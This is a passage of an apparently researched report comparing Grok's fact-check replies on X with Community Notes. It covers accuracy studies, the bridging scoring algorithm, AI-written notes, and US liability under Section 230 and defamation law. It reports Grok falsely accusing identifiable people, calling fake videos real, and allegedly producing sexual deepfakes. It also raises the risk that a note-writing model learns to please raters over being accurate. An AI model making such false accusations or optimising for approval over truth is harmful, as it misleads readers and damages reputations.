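| NPR | Six chatbots, including Grok, July 2026 | Questions based on state falsehoods | About three quarters debunked |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the spread. The BBC test gave the model five options that always included the right answer. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test without the options for one day in April, Grok 4's accuracy fell by 13 points. Forum AI's figure counts any answer with a factual error, even if the rest was sound.

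The questions with a false detail are probably closest to what happens on X, where a misleading post often gets the event right but changes the number, the place or the person responsible. The researchers altered real stories in this way and found that GPT-5's accuracy dropped to 19%, while Grok 4 did best of the four models tested. But Grok 4 explicitly identified only 59% of the false details. Sometimes its search found the correct facts and it gave the right answer without pointing out that the question was wrong. A multiple-choice test gives full marks for such an answer, but under a viral post it could leave readers unaware that the post contained an error.

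Across the six models, Suzgun and colleagues traced 71.5% of wrong answers to searches that found either nothing useful or a related source with different details. When a model found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one model answered 10% after finding a figure of 10–12% on an English industry site. The large fact-checker comparison by Renault and colleagues used only English-language requests, although about half of the questions to Grok in the spring of 2025 were in other languages. Its results may therefore overstate how reliable Grok is for many of its users.

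A separate study led by Matthew DeVerna tested how well models do with good evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how 15 models from other companies had to predict the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. The researchers scored them on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six possible ratings equally. One setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when it received summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. But those articles came from the same fact-checkers whose ratings the models had to predict, so the test mostly measured whether a model could use an existing answer, and new claims don't have one yet.

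Comparing verdicts with search results is also important, because a user who could not ask a chatbot would probably use a search engine. NPR ran the same 30 questions through search engines and checked how often the tools failed to challenge a falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots were a good place to start. He also recommended asking them to look at the evidence again because the second answer is usually better, but other people reading a thread on X may see only the first answer.

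### How readers respond

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also tested whether such verdicts change minds. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, they showed participants fact-checks written by AI models. The participants' beliefs became more accurate, by amounts comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checking.

When the researchers disclosed that a fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded to it differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Readers on X nearly always know which bot they are reading, because its name is on the reply, so the experiment's result for an anonymous fact-check is less relevant to X than the result with Grok's name attached.

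Users who request fact-checks from Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite is true of Perplexity. Users from both parties are more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots also rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters did the same in earlier research, so this difference alone is not evidence that the bots are biased.

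In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks from a popular chatbot of the time. The chatbot identified most of the false headlines correctly, but its checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the chatbot wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. The model is several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence of Grok's today, but people's reactions to its errors are less likely to be out of date.

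People do not seem to discount a fact-check just because a machine wrote it. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment with 291 US participants, who trusted AI more to scan posts for warning signs and people more to weigh evidence from several sources. Judging a video from a war a few hours after it appears requires weighing evidence in this way.

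Calling a true post false may be as common a danger as endorsing a false one. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Only 8% of verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true", so Grok gives people an answer they can rarely get elsewhere. A correct answer can restore confidence in accurate information, but wrongly calling a post false gives people who already doubted it a reason to reject it. Wack and Warren could not observe which effect Grok's replies had in the threads they collected, because a public reply doesn't show what its readers went on to believe.

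## How Community Notes decides what to show

One volunteer proposes a Community Note, others rate it, and a program turns their ratings into a score. X shows the note under the post only if the score is high enough. The score depends on agreement between people who usually disagree, so a note that a large majority supports can still stay hidden. Grok's replies, by contrast, go public without needing anyone's approval.

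### From draft to displayed note

New contributors start by rating other people's notes, and they can write their own once their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes often enough. To write a note, a contributor marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why in a few lines and usually links to a source. Other contributors then rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and can tick reasons for their choice.

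Every note begins with the status "Needs More Ratings". In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to become "Helpful" and five to become "Not Helpful", according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X. Under a March 2025 change to its documentation, X holds every qualifying note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note would soon lose its "Helpful" status. Later ratings can still remove that status.

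### The bridging algorithm

The pilot version of Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, used the simplest method of choosing notes, which was to count votes. A note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which left the system open to manipulation by any group that voted together. *Birdwatch* (2022), by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter (now X), describes the method that replaced vote counting.

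Their program treats "Helpful" as 1 and "Not Helpful" as 0, and tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all raters to mark notes helpful. The rater intercept, i(rater), is how generous a rater is compared with everyone else. The two factors, f(rater) and f(note), are positions on a single scale of viewpoints. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept, i(note), is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint, and it serves as the note's score.

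The program produces the scale of viewpoints by finding the numbers that best reproduce the ratings people gave. Nobody defines the scale's meaning in advance, but it closely follows political leaning. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that negative values correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones.

A simplified case shows why this differs from counting votes. Suppose 80% of raters belong to camp A, with a factor of +1, and 20% to camp B, with a factor of −1. Set μ and the rater intercepts to zero. All of camp A and none of camp B rate the first note helpful, while 80% of each camp rate the second note helpful. Each note gets 80% helpful ratings overall.

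For the first note, the formula has to produce 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B:

- i + f = 1 and i − f = 0, so i = 0.5 and f = 0.5

For the second, it has to produce 0.8 in both:

- i + f = 0.8 and i − f = 0.8, so i = 0.8 and f = 0

The second note scores clearly higher. The first note's score doesn't depend on the size of the larger camp. If camp A supplied 99% of the raters, 99% of the ratings would be "helpful", but the intercept would still be 0.5.

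In the 2022 system, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown, and a note at −0.08 or below was labeled "Not Helpful". The toy scores cannot be compared with those thresholds because the toy example sets μ to zero, so a note's score includes the general tendency to rate notes helpful, which the real program subtracts. The toy example also omits regularization, a penalty that keeps numbers small unless the ratings justify larger ones. X has since added further models and checks, so the intercept alone does not decide every case.

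Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors, so the program penalizes a note's score (i) five times as heavily as a viewpoint factor (f) of the same size. If only camp A has rated a note, always as helpful, the ratings require only that i + f = 1. The program chooses the values with the lowest penalty, 0.15i² + 0.03f², which are i = 1/6 and f = 5/6. It therefore attributes most of the praise to the camp's viewpoint until someone from the other camp also rates the note helpful.

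Notes with few ratings score lower as a side effect of the penalty that pulls scores toward zero. Li and Bakker explain that this penalty stays the same however many people have rated a note, while the evidence pulling the score away from zero grows with each rating. A good note on an obscure post may stay hidden just because few people have rated it.

The 2022 version also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, those with no early ratings to check, and those who had written too many poorly received notes. This removed roughly half of the raters. This filtering makes sabotage harder, but it also excludes people who often disagree with the consensus.

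The score measures agreement, not truth. Both camps can share a mistake, and a correct note can fail because one camp dislikes it. Still, the notes that researchers have checked look accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and others that found 97% of the notes it checked about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccine notes can draw on plenty of authoritative sources, though, and a note about a two-hour-old video would be harder to get right.

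Wojcik and colleagues also tested whether the notes inform people. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, those who saw notes picked by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes picked by the old vote count. The company had used that survey to choose between algorithms, which would tend to overstate the effect of the winning one. In a new survey in April 2022, the figure for the new method was 26%.

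### What notes achieve, and how few appear

Displaying a note reduces the spread of a post. In Twitter's randomised test, people who could see notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who could not. Outside researchers have found larger effects. In a 2025 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with estimates of how the same posts would have spread without them, and found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and found that a note roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post.

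However, a note can only affect what happens after it appears. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts by then, cutting the rest by 46% lowers the total by about 9%. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its displayed note. ISD also says that most views come in the first hours and that the system struggles during fast-moving crises.

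Most notes never appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US think tank R Street, reports that X displayed 8.9% of notes written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI from September 2025 to March 2026. The great majority remained in "Needs More Ratings", some because too few people had rated them and others because their support came from one side. Both situations look the same to the note's writer. A separate rule in the program blocks notes with one-sided support even when most of their ratings are positive, in case raters from the other side support them later.

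X could lower the threshold for showing notes, but ISD suspects that people trust notes partly because they avoid the most divisive subjects. Showing more notes on those subjects could reduce trust. The European Commission began investigating the system's effectiveness in December 2023.

The supply of volunteers is also a problem. The online publication Indicator found that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% as the programme contracted in 2025. Groups can also organise to vote notes down. Columbia Journalism Review describes a conspiracy account, Shadow of Ezra, whose post about Jacqueline Kennedy received a "Helpful" note after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost its "Helpful" status. The campaign may not have caused this, since notes lose their status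 for other reasons too, but the reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another one.

### Posts that people had asked Grok about

Wack and Warren's study allows the most direct comparison of the two systems because it follows the same posts through both. From their sample of questions put to Grok, Wack and Warren kept the ones concerning 29,294 posts that were still online and had started a thread. They left out replies, which rarely get notes.

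Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of these posts, compared with 4.9% in Bobek and colleagues' broader sample, and X displayed one on 3.3%. Contributors concentrate on popular posts, as posts with at least one note had 33.6% of all likes in Wack and Warren's sample. But posts with a displayed note had only 5.3% of likes, so approved notes are scarce even among popular posts.

Grok was far quicker, with a median delay of 59 seconds. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which is shorter than ISD's 15 hours partly because it is measured from the question rather than the post. Of the posts that eventually had a displayed note, only 5.7% already had one when the first person asked Grok. The delay seems to come mostly from rating, since the median first note was written about half an hour after the first question.

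About half of Grok's clear verdicts on these posts were "true", a verdict Community Notes cannot display. Contributors had written 2,981 notes defending 1,557 of the questioned posts, and none of those notes appeared.

Wack and Warren traced this to the scoring code of August 2026. Two rules can promote a note to "Helpful" status, and both skip notes that classify the post as "not misleading". The three rules that reject notes apply to these notes as well. A note defending a post can therefore be rejected but can never reach "Helpful" status, whatever its ratings. On the questioned posts, 60.6% of the ratings for these notes were "Helpful", against 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading. These are raw percentages, so they do not show that raters from both camps agreed.

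In March 2022, X stopped giving statuses to notes saying a post was not misleading, explaining that raters often thought the tweet did not need a note. It later allowed these notes to receive a negative status, but not "Helpful". Wack and Warren examined that year's ratings and found X's reason weak. Raters chose "not needed" in 11.2% of their negative ratings of these notes, compared with 49.4% for notes calling a post misleading. X says it plans to let these notes receive "Helpful" status. This calls for some care, because a label confirming a post's central claim could also make a misleading caption or an exaggerated conclusion seem more credible.

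Grok and Community Notes sometimes contradict each other under the same post. X displayed 171 notes on 152 posts that Grok had judged true. The researchers used an AI model to sort these notes. It classified 57.3% as calling the post's central claim false and another 37.4% as objecting only to something else, such as the framing or missing context. No human checked these classifications, but the company's chatbot and a note on its platform seem to have contradicted each other on dozens of posts.

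### Grok now writes most displayed notes

Since 2025, the division between the two systems has become much less clear. X announced a way for AI programs to propose notes in July 2025 and admitted the first one on 2 September. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic idea, in which people and AI both write notes but only people rate them. People would still need to write notes on breaking news, niche subjects and topics that AI overlooks.

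By November 2025, the most productive contributor was an AI writer that X's system had named "zesty walnut grackle". Indicator counted 1,143 notes by it, 174 of them rated helpful. AI writers produced about 22.9% of helpful notes in mid-February 2026, and Indicator expected them to reach half by December. They reached that share in May, when eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes over three weeks. Indicator criticised this concentration and described the people behind the bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. X's Keith Coleman replied that the growing number of AI notes showed how much people valued them.

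The company's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of all displayed notes in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, whose team built it. It drafts notes with two versions of Grok, one of which has extra training on Community Notes data. The company therefore supplies both the chatbot that answers in the thread and the program that writes most of the notes displayed above it.

Questions to Grok also affect which posts the Community Writer considers. X gives AI writers lists of posts that users seem to doubt, based partly on replies such as "@grok is this true?". A single such signal can be enough to put a post on the longest list. The same question may therefore lead Grok to answer publicly within a minute and, separately, to draft a note.

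The draft goes through much more screening than the reply. Software first discards posts that are unlikely to earn a note. Other models then reject drafts that look unhelpful, repeat an earlier mistake or have weak sources. One of these checks targets the sort of error Grok made with war footage. If a draft says that a video is out of context, its cited source must contain exactly the same video. In June, the Community Writer examined 116,599 posts from the longest list. It drafted notes on 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed a note on 946, or 1.2% of the posts with a draft.

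The filters are meant to predict approval, so the other 98.8% included accurate notes that would have divided raters or that too few people would have seen. But when a user tags the same company's model, the public normally sees the first draft of its answer.

People still decide which notes appear, and the Community Writer has to meet the same public scoring rules as everyone else. It also uses the same interface as outside AI writers, but it has some advantage over them. X forbids users of the interface to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model on X's content, while the company's own writer uses a version of Grok trained to write notes.

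Volunteer raters seem to like AI-written notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning raters.

X nevertheless displayed 13.07% of these AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, the reverse of what R Street found. The results differ mainly because the studies compared different sets of notes. R Street included all notes on X, including the many that people write on posts few others see. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, people usually wrote their notes before the AI did, because X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median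 AI note had 22. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes.

Writing notes faster also does little to shorten the wait for raters. R Street found that, among notes that reached a final status, AI-written notes took a median of 6.0 hours and human-written notes took 6.3 hours, a difference that could be due to chance.

On 5 February 2026, X began trying a more cooperative method, in which a contributor's request for a note also prompts an AI draft that others can rate and suggest changes to (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). De, Slaughter and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Suggestions improved the notes, particularly when they challenged the draft's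 main claim. But these notes were still shown less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. The AI also decides which suggestions to accept, so volunteers can block the final text but can't directly control what it says.

Training a model on what raters liked carries a longer-term risk. The model learns to write notes that raters like, and they may like a note for its neutral tone and respectable links as well as its accuracy. Raters can catch a credible-looking but inaccurate note only if they check the sources themselves. The more notes the model supplies, the more the system depends on volunteers to do this checking.

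### How the two systems compare

| | Grok's public replies | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Code | System prompt published, but not the model or its search rules | Scoring code published |
| Data | No full public record | Notes, ratings and status history published after about 48 hours |
| Outside veto | None before publication | Volunteers' ratings decide whether a note appears |
| Speed | Median of 59 seconds | Median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok |
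| Coverage | Answers most questions | Displayed note on 3.3% of questioned posts |
| "True" verdicts | 51.4% of clear verdicts | Never displayed |
| Sources | Named or linked in 30.4% of answers | Linked in 87.8% of human notes and all AI notes |
| Who signs it | The company's own account | A writer under a pseudonym |

The speed and coverage figures come from Wack and Warren's sample, and the information about links in notes comes from R Street. X requires a source link in any note that an AI writer submits. No such rule applies in practice to Grok's replies. In the sample, 59.8% of them referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence at all.

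Community Notes and Grok differ most in openness. Wack and Warren could download every note since January 2021 (more than 3.1 million, with over 235 million ratings) and read the rule that kept some of them hidden. To study Grok's answers, they had to sample public posts through a commercial tool and look for the replies one by one. Outsiders can rerun the calculation that decides whether a note is shown, but nobody outside the company can do this for Grok's verdicts.

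Responsibility is harder to assign for a wrong Community Note than for a wrong Grok reply. Grok's replies come from an account that plainly belongs to the operator, whereas a note is written by a contributor under an invented name and chosen by a crowd of raters, so X can say that the users decided. R Street found no public record of who ran the AI writers. X has since published a list of the Community Writer's accounts along with its code, which shows who runs that program but not the others. X wrote the scoring rules for all notes, including the rule that prevents notes from defending a post.

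The volunteers' veto is also narrower than accountability in Bovens's sense. Raters can keep a bad note from appearing, but they cannot demand an explanation from X or impose any consequence on it.

### Could volunteers rate Grok's verdicts?

X already puts notes written by Grok through this process, so it could in principle do the same with Grok's replies. The first obstacle is the number of ratings needed. In autumn 2025 there were some 68,000 fact-checking replies a day, so ten ratings for each would come to 680,000 a day. In R Street's seven months of data, volunteers gave notes about 35.5 million ratings, or roughly 174,000 a day. Rating every reply would therefore take almost four times as many ratings as volunteers gave to all notes, although the paywall may have reduced the number of replies since autumn 2025.

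Few Grok replies would have enough raters, because the typical reply gets only a few dozen views and only some of those readers would be Community Notes contributors. X could restrict rating to replies with large audiences, where a mistake does the most damage. But replies about an obscure private person would then usually go unreviewed, even if their few readers were that person's neighbours or colleagues.

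Timing is harder to solve. If X held replies back until people had rated them, the 30-minute minimum for notes alone would be about thirty times Grok's median delay, and most replies would never be published. If X published first and withdrew bad replies later, readers would still get replies quickly, but corrections would probably come hours after most readers had left. A "not yet rated" label would be accurate and easy to add, but most replies would carry it permanently.

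A rating also applies to one particular text, and Grok writes a new reply each time. Under the video of the destroyed airport, approval of one reply would not have applied to the next. Volunteers could instead rate a single verdict for each post, which Grok would have to repeat, but that would amount to a Community Note with a different author.

The formula would need changes as well. Half of Grok's clear verdicts are "true", and the current rules would bar all of these from approval. Raters would also know that Grok wrote the text, and the formula adjusts for people who rate every note generously but not for people who favor one author. If most raters in both camps liked Grok, all its replies would score higher, whether or not they were correct. X could add a term for this or hide the author's name during rating, though raters may recognize Grok's style.

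Bridging would be most useful for the political verdicts on which people suspect Grok of bias, because left-leaning and right-leaning users would be unlikely to both find a slanted reply helpful. It would protect much less against errors that have nothing to do with politics. If Grok names the wrong man in a video of an assault, users on both sides can find the reply helpful because none of them knows him.

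A more modest use of the crowd would avoid most of these problems. Whenever X displays a note, it could search the thread for Grok replies that contradict it and attach the note to those replies. X has both texts, and in the airport case Grok began citing the new note almost immediately. This would need no extra ratings, but by Wack and Warren's figures it could reach only about one in thirty questioned posts.

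## Liability in the United States: Section 230, defamation and consumer law

Unlike the volunteers who rate Community Notes, a court can order a company to explain its AI's wrong verdict and pay for the harm it caused. But in the United States, Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, may bar the claim. If it doesn't, the plaintiff still has to prove an ordinary legal wrong, usually defamation, and most wrong verdicts are not defamatory.

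### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that is partly responsible for a text therefore loses the protection for it, even if someone else is also responsible.

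Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, applies this test to Grok's public replies and treats the post and the reply as separate pieces of information. Suppose a user posts a video of an assault and names an innocent man as the attacker. Another user tags Grok, which replies that he is the attacker. X has a very strong defence for hosting the post because the first user wrote it. That defence doesn't automatically extend to the reply, because a court would have to ask who created or developed it.

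Section 230 usually protects a platform from liability for a user's post even after someone complains about it. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Espinha v. Elite Universe, a July 2025 California ruling about a website that refused to take down accusations of involvement with scammers. The court found the website immune, although the plaintiffs said that even the user who wrote the posts had agreed to their removal. The innocent man in the example could sue the person who named him, but he probably could not make X pay damages for leaving the post up.

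Courts disagree more about ranking. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, contrasts two federal appeals court rulings. In Force v. Facebook (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 covered algorithms that suggested Hamas content to users. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims that it recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. A New York appeals court rejected the Anderson approach in July 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). X's liability for promoting a disputed post may therefore depend on where the plaintiff sues.

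### The argument that Grok's reply is protected

X's best argument is that Grok is a neutral tool for handling other people's information. The user asks the question, the post contains the claim, and the evidence comes from websites and other posts. In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group (2019), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, protected a social network's recommendations and notifications because they were "content-neutral tools used to facilitate communications". On this view, Grok is a more elaborate tool for finding and presenting what others have written.

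The company could also cite part of a Ninth Circuit case, Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com. The court refused to protect a flat-sharing website for requiring users to answer discriminatory questions. But it protected the site's open "Additional Comments" box, because the prompt beside it was generic and did not encourage anything illegal. X could compare that box to the one where people type questions to Grok, since X does not tell them whom to ask about.

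Some legal scholars accept a version of this argument. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an article by Louis Shaheen, who concludes that the statute's wording shields generative AI platforms because their output stems from what users type. Shaheen thinks this result is too broad and harmful, and would limit the protection to companies that take steps to prevent harm. Veronica Arias similarly argues that an AI platform is not the speaker, because all of a model's content ultimately comes from third parties.

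X itself also won in Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), where a federal court in California held that a platform doesn't lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate content. However, a moderation system decides what happens to users' posts, and it can do that without publishing anything new about them.

The neutral-tool argument is strongest when Grok quotes a news article word for word and links to it. If the quoted passage is false, the article's author made the mistake. Section 230 can cover verbatim republication, and X could argue that Grok did little more than a search engine does.

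### The argument that the reply is the company's own content

The comparison with the comment box on Roommates.com fails in an important respect. Users wrote what appeared in that box, but on X the company's model writes the answer that may harm someone, in response to a user's question.

Courts often ask whether a service made a "material contribution" to whatever makes the content unlawful. Correcting a typing error in a defamatory post would not count, because the post was already defamatory. Roommates.com did contribute, because it required users to give the discriminatory answers. When Grok issues a false verdict, the potentially unlawful part is the false assertion, which Grok itself writes.

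In Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, the defendant sold reports based on public records. The plaintiffs said the defendant's own processing of those records had introduced the inaccuracies, and the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar their claims. The ruling is an answer to the objection that Grok works only from other people's text. Villanueva considers the case a closer analogy to Grok than Dyroff.

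It fits some of Grok's known errors very well. For example, Grok relied on accurate news reports when it described an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real. None of the outlets had said the video was real, so Grok introduced the error itself.

Two cases in the roundup on Eric Goldman's blog also involve something close to a public verdict. In Niedziela v. Viator (2025), a falling branch injured a woman on a tour she had booked through Viator, which had given the tour a "Badge of Excellence". The court accepted that the badge could be Viator's own contribution to the listing, because it allegedly reflected the company's assessment of the tour. It distinguished the badge from Yelp's star ratings, which only average users' opinions. On that reasoning, a Grok verdict resembles the badge, while a Community Note's "Helpful" status is closer to the stars. If the company's own AI drafted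 the note, however, the text would still be the company's work.

The second case, Paul v. Brattin (2025), concerned a Missouri state senator who shared a post falsely identifying a man as the gunman at the Kansas City Chiefs' Super Bowl parade and added the words "CLOSE THE BORDER". The court refused him immunity for his own post. Goldman agreed that Section 230 did not cover the added words, but thought the claim should have failed because they were harmless. A reply from Grok saying that an accusation is true would be far more damaging than the senator's words.

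Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, took the same view in 2023, telling The Washington Post that the law would not be a defence when ChatGPT creates the content in dispute. His opinion may persuade a judge but does not bind one, because courts interpret the text Congress passed and give little weight to what its drafters say decades later.

The argument against Section 230 immunity is stronger than the argument for it when Grok misstates something its sources reported correctly. It is weaker when Grok paraphrases a source that was already false, because the falsehood came from someone else, even though Grok chose the wording and presented the claim as true. A court could reasonably decide the second case either way.

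| Content | Who created it | Is the company likely to have immunity? | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disputed post | A user | Yes | Espinha |
| X's recommendation of the post | A user wrote it and X promoted it | Probably, but courts disagree | Force; Anderson went the other way |
| A passage Grok quotes exactly | An outside source | Probably | Rulings on republication |
| Grok's paraphrase of a false source | The source and Grok | Unclear | None |
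| An error Grok introduces | Grok | Probably not | Henderson |

### What courts have said about generative AI

The most relevant ruling of 2026 is Bouck v. Meta, a case about advertisements. Investors who lost money after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads for a penny-stock scam said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates extra text and images to promote an advertiser's message. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence on 24 March. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta".

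This directly counters the argument that a chatbot's output belongs to the person who prompted it. A question such as "Is this true?" also contributes much less to the chatbot's answer than the scammers' message did to the ads.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar lawsuit, Suddeth v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified scam ads. He held that the scammers alone had created the false content and that Meta had only helped distribute it. Applied to X, the two rulings would protect the company when it ranks a user's post but not when Grok adds a false statement underneath.

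Bouck has limits as a precedent. Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. In June, he dismissed the investors' case because a federal law on securities lawsuits barred their state-law claims. That law applied because of their own argument against immunity. If Meta had helped to write the false ads, the case was about Meta's own false statements in connection with a sale of securities. A defamation plaintiff would not face that obstacle, but the case shows that plaintiffs can overcome Section 230 and still lose.

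No American court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers a platform's own AI reply to a user's post, although German courts have held operators responsible for what their AI writes. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still called the statute's application to AI that evaluates or summarises content "an issue of first impression", one no court has settled.

The closest pending case, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), concerns images. It is a proposed class action filed in California on 23 January. The lead plaintiff had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and she says she found the next day that Grok had turned it into a revealing bikini picture and posted it on X, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. In late September, a judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according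 to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Three teenagers from Tennessee have brought another case over sexual images. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) identified that case as a possible test of Section 230.

A ruling in either case would help show whether a court considers Grok's output the company's own. It would not settle every dispute about Grok's verdicts on posts, because Grok's factual answers depend more heavily on text that other people wrote.

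In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Blaming the user would not be enough to secure immunity under Section 230, because the statute covers anyone responsible "in part" for content, so a user and the company can both be providers of the same output.

X Corp. could argue that it only hosts Grok's replies and that a different company, the group's AI business, generates them. If a court accepted this, X Corp. might be immune while the AI company was not. A plaintiff would then need to sue the AI company. The deepfake class action names the AI companies as defendants.

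An appeals court may take years to answer these questions. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in California v. Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) criticised the decision for making early dismissals harder to get. A trial judge can still ask the appeals court to take a question early, as one did in litigation over casino-style games in app stores. Otherwise, a company that loses its first motion must continue the case or settle, which gives plaintiffs some bargaining power and appeals courts fewer chances to clarify the law.

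Companies don't always raise Section 230 as a defence. Quinn Emanuel found that courts had decided most early generative AI cases on other grounds. In one of them, Garcia v. Character Technologies, the court let claims over a chatbot's alleged harm to a child proceed, focusing on how the company had designed the product.

Congress could settle the matter by amending Section 230. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove the law's immunity for claims involving generative AI, but the Senate did not pass it. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for harm.

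### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

The details vary by state, but a defamation plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. Most of Grok's known errors do not meet these requirements. For example, its claim that a giant anaconda was real and its mistakes about the destroyed airport did not damage anyone's reputation.

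A verdict is most clearly defamatory when it confirms a false accusation against an identifiable person. Grok can also make a new accusation, as it did against the woman it named in its reply about the Texas floods. Wrongly calling a true post "false" is less likely to defame its author, because it may imply only that the author was mistaken. If Grok added that the author had fabricated the evidence, the author would have a much stronger claim.

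The company's liability also depends on the AI's wording. "This man has a conviction for assault" is a statement of fact that a court can check, while "This account seems unreliable" is closer to an opinion. Adding a phrase such as "reports suggest" does not necessarily protect the company, since readers may still conclude that the accusation is true.

Two cases show how courts have applied these rules to chatbots. The first, Walters v. OpenAI, began when a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT wrongly stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, of embezzling money from a foundation. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, suspected an error and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up.

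A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and knew from experience that it produced "flat-out fictional responses". The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". It also found no fault by OpenAI and no damages, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual harm.

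Each of these reasons alone would have defeated the claim, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a reader believed a chatbot and someone lost their job as a result. The court's treatment of disclaimers could still have a large effect. Goldman points out that if standard warnings are enough to prevent liability, little of this kind of litigation will remain.

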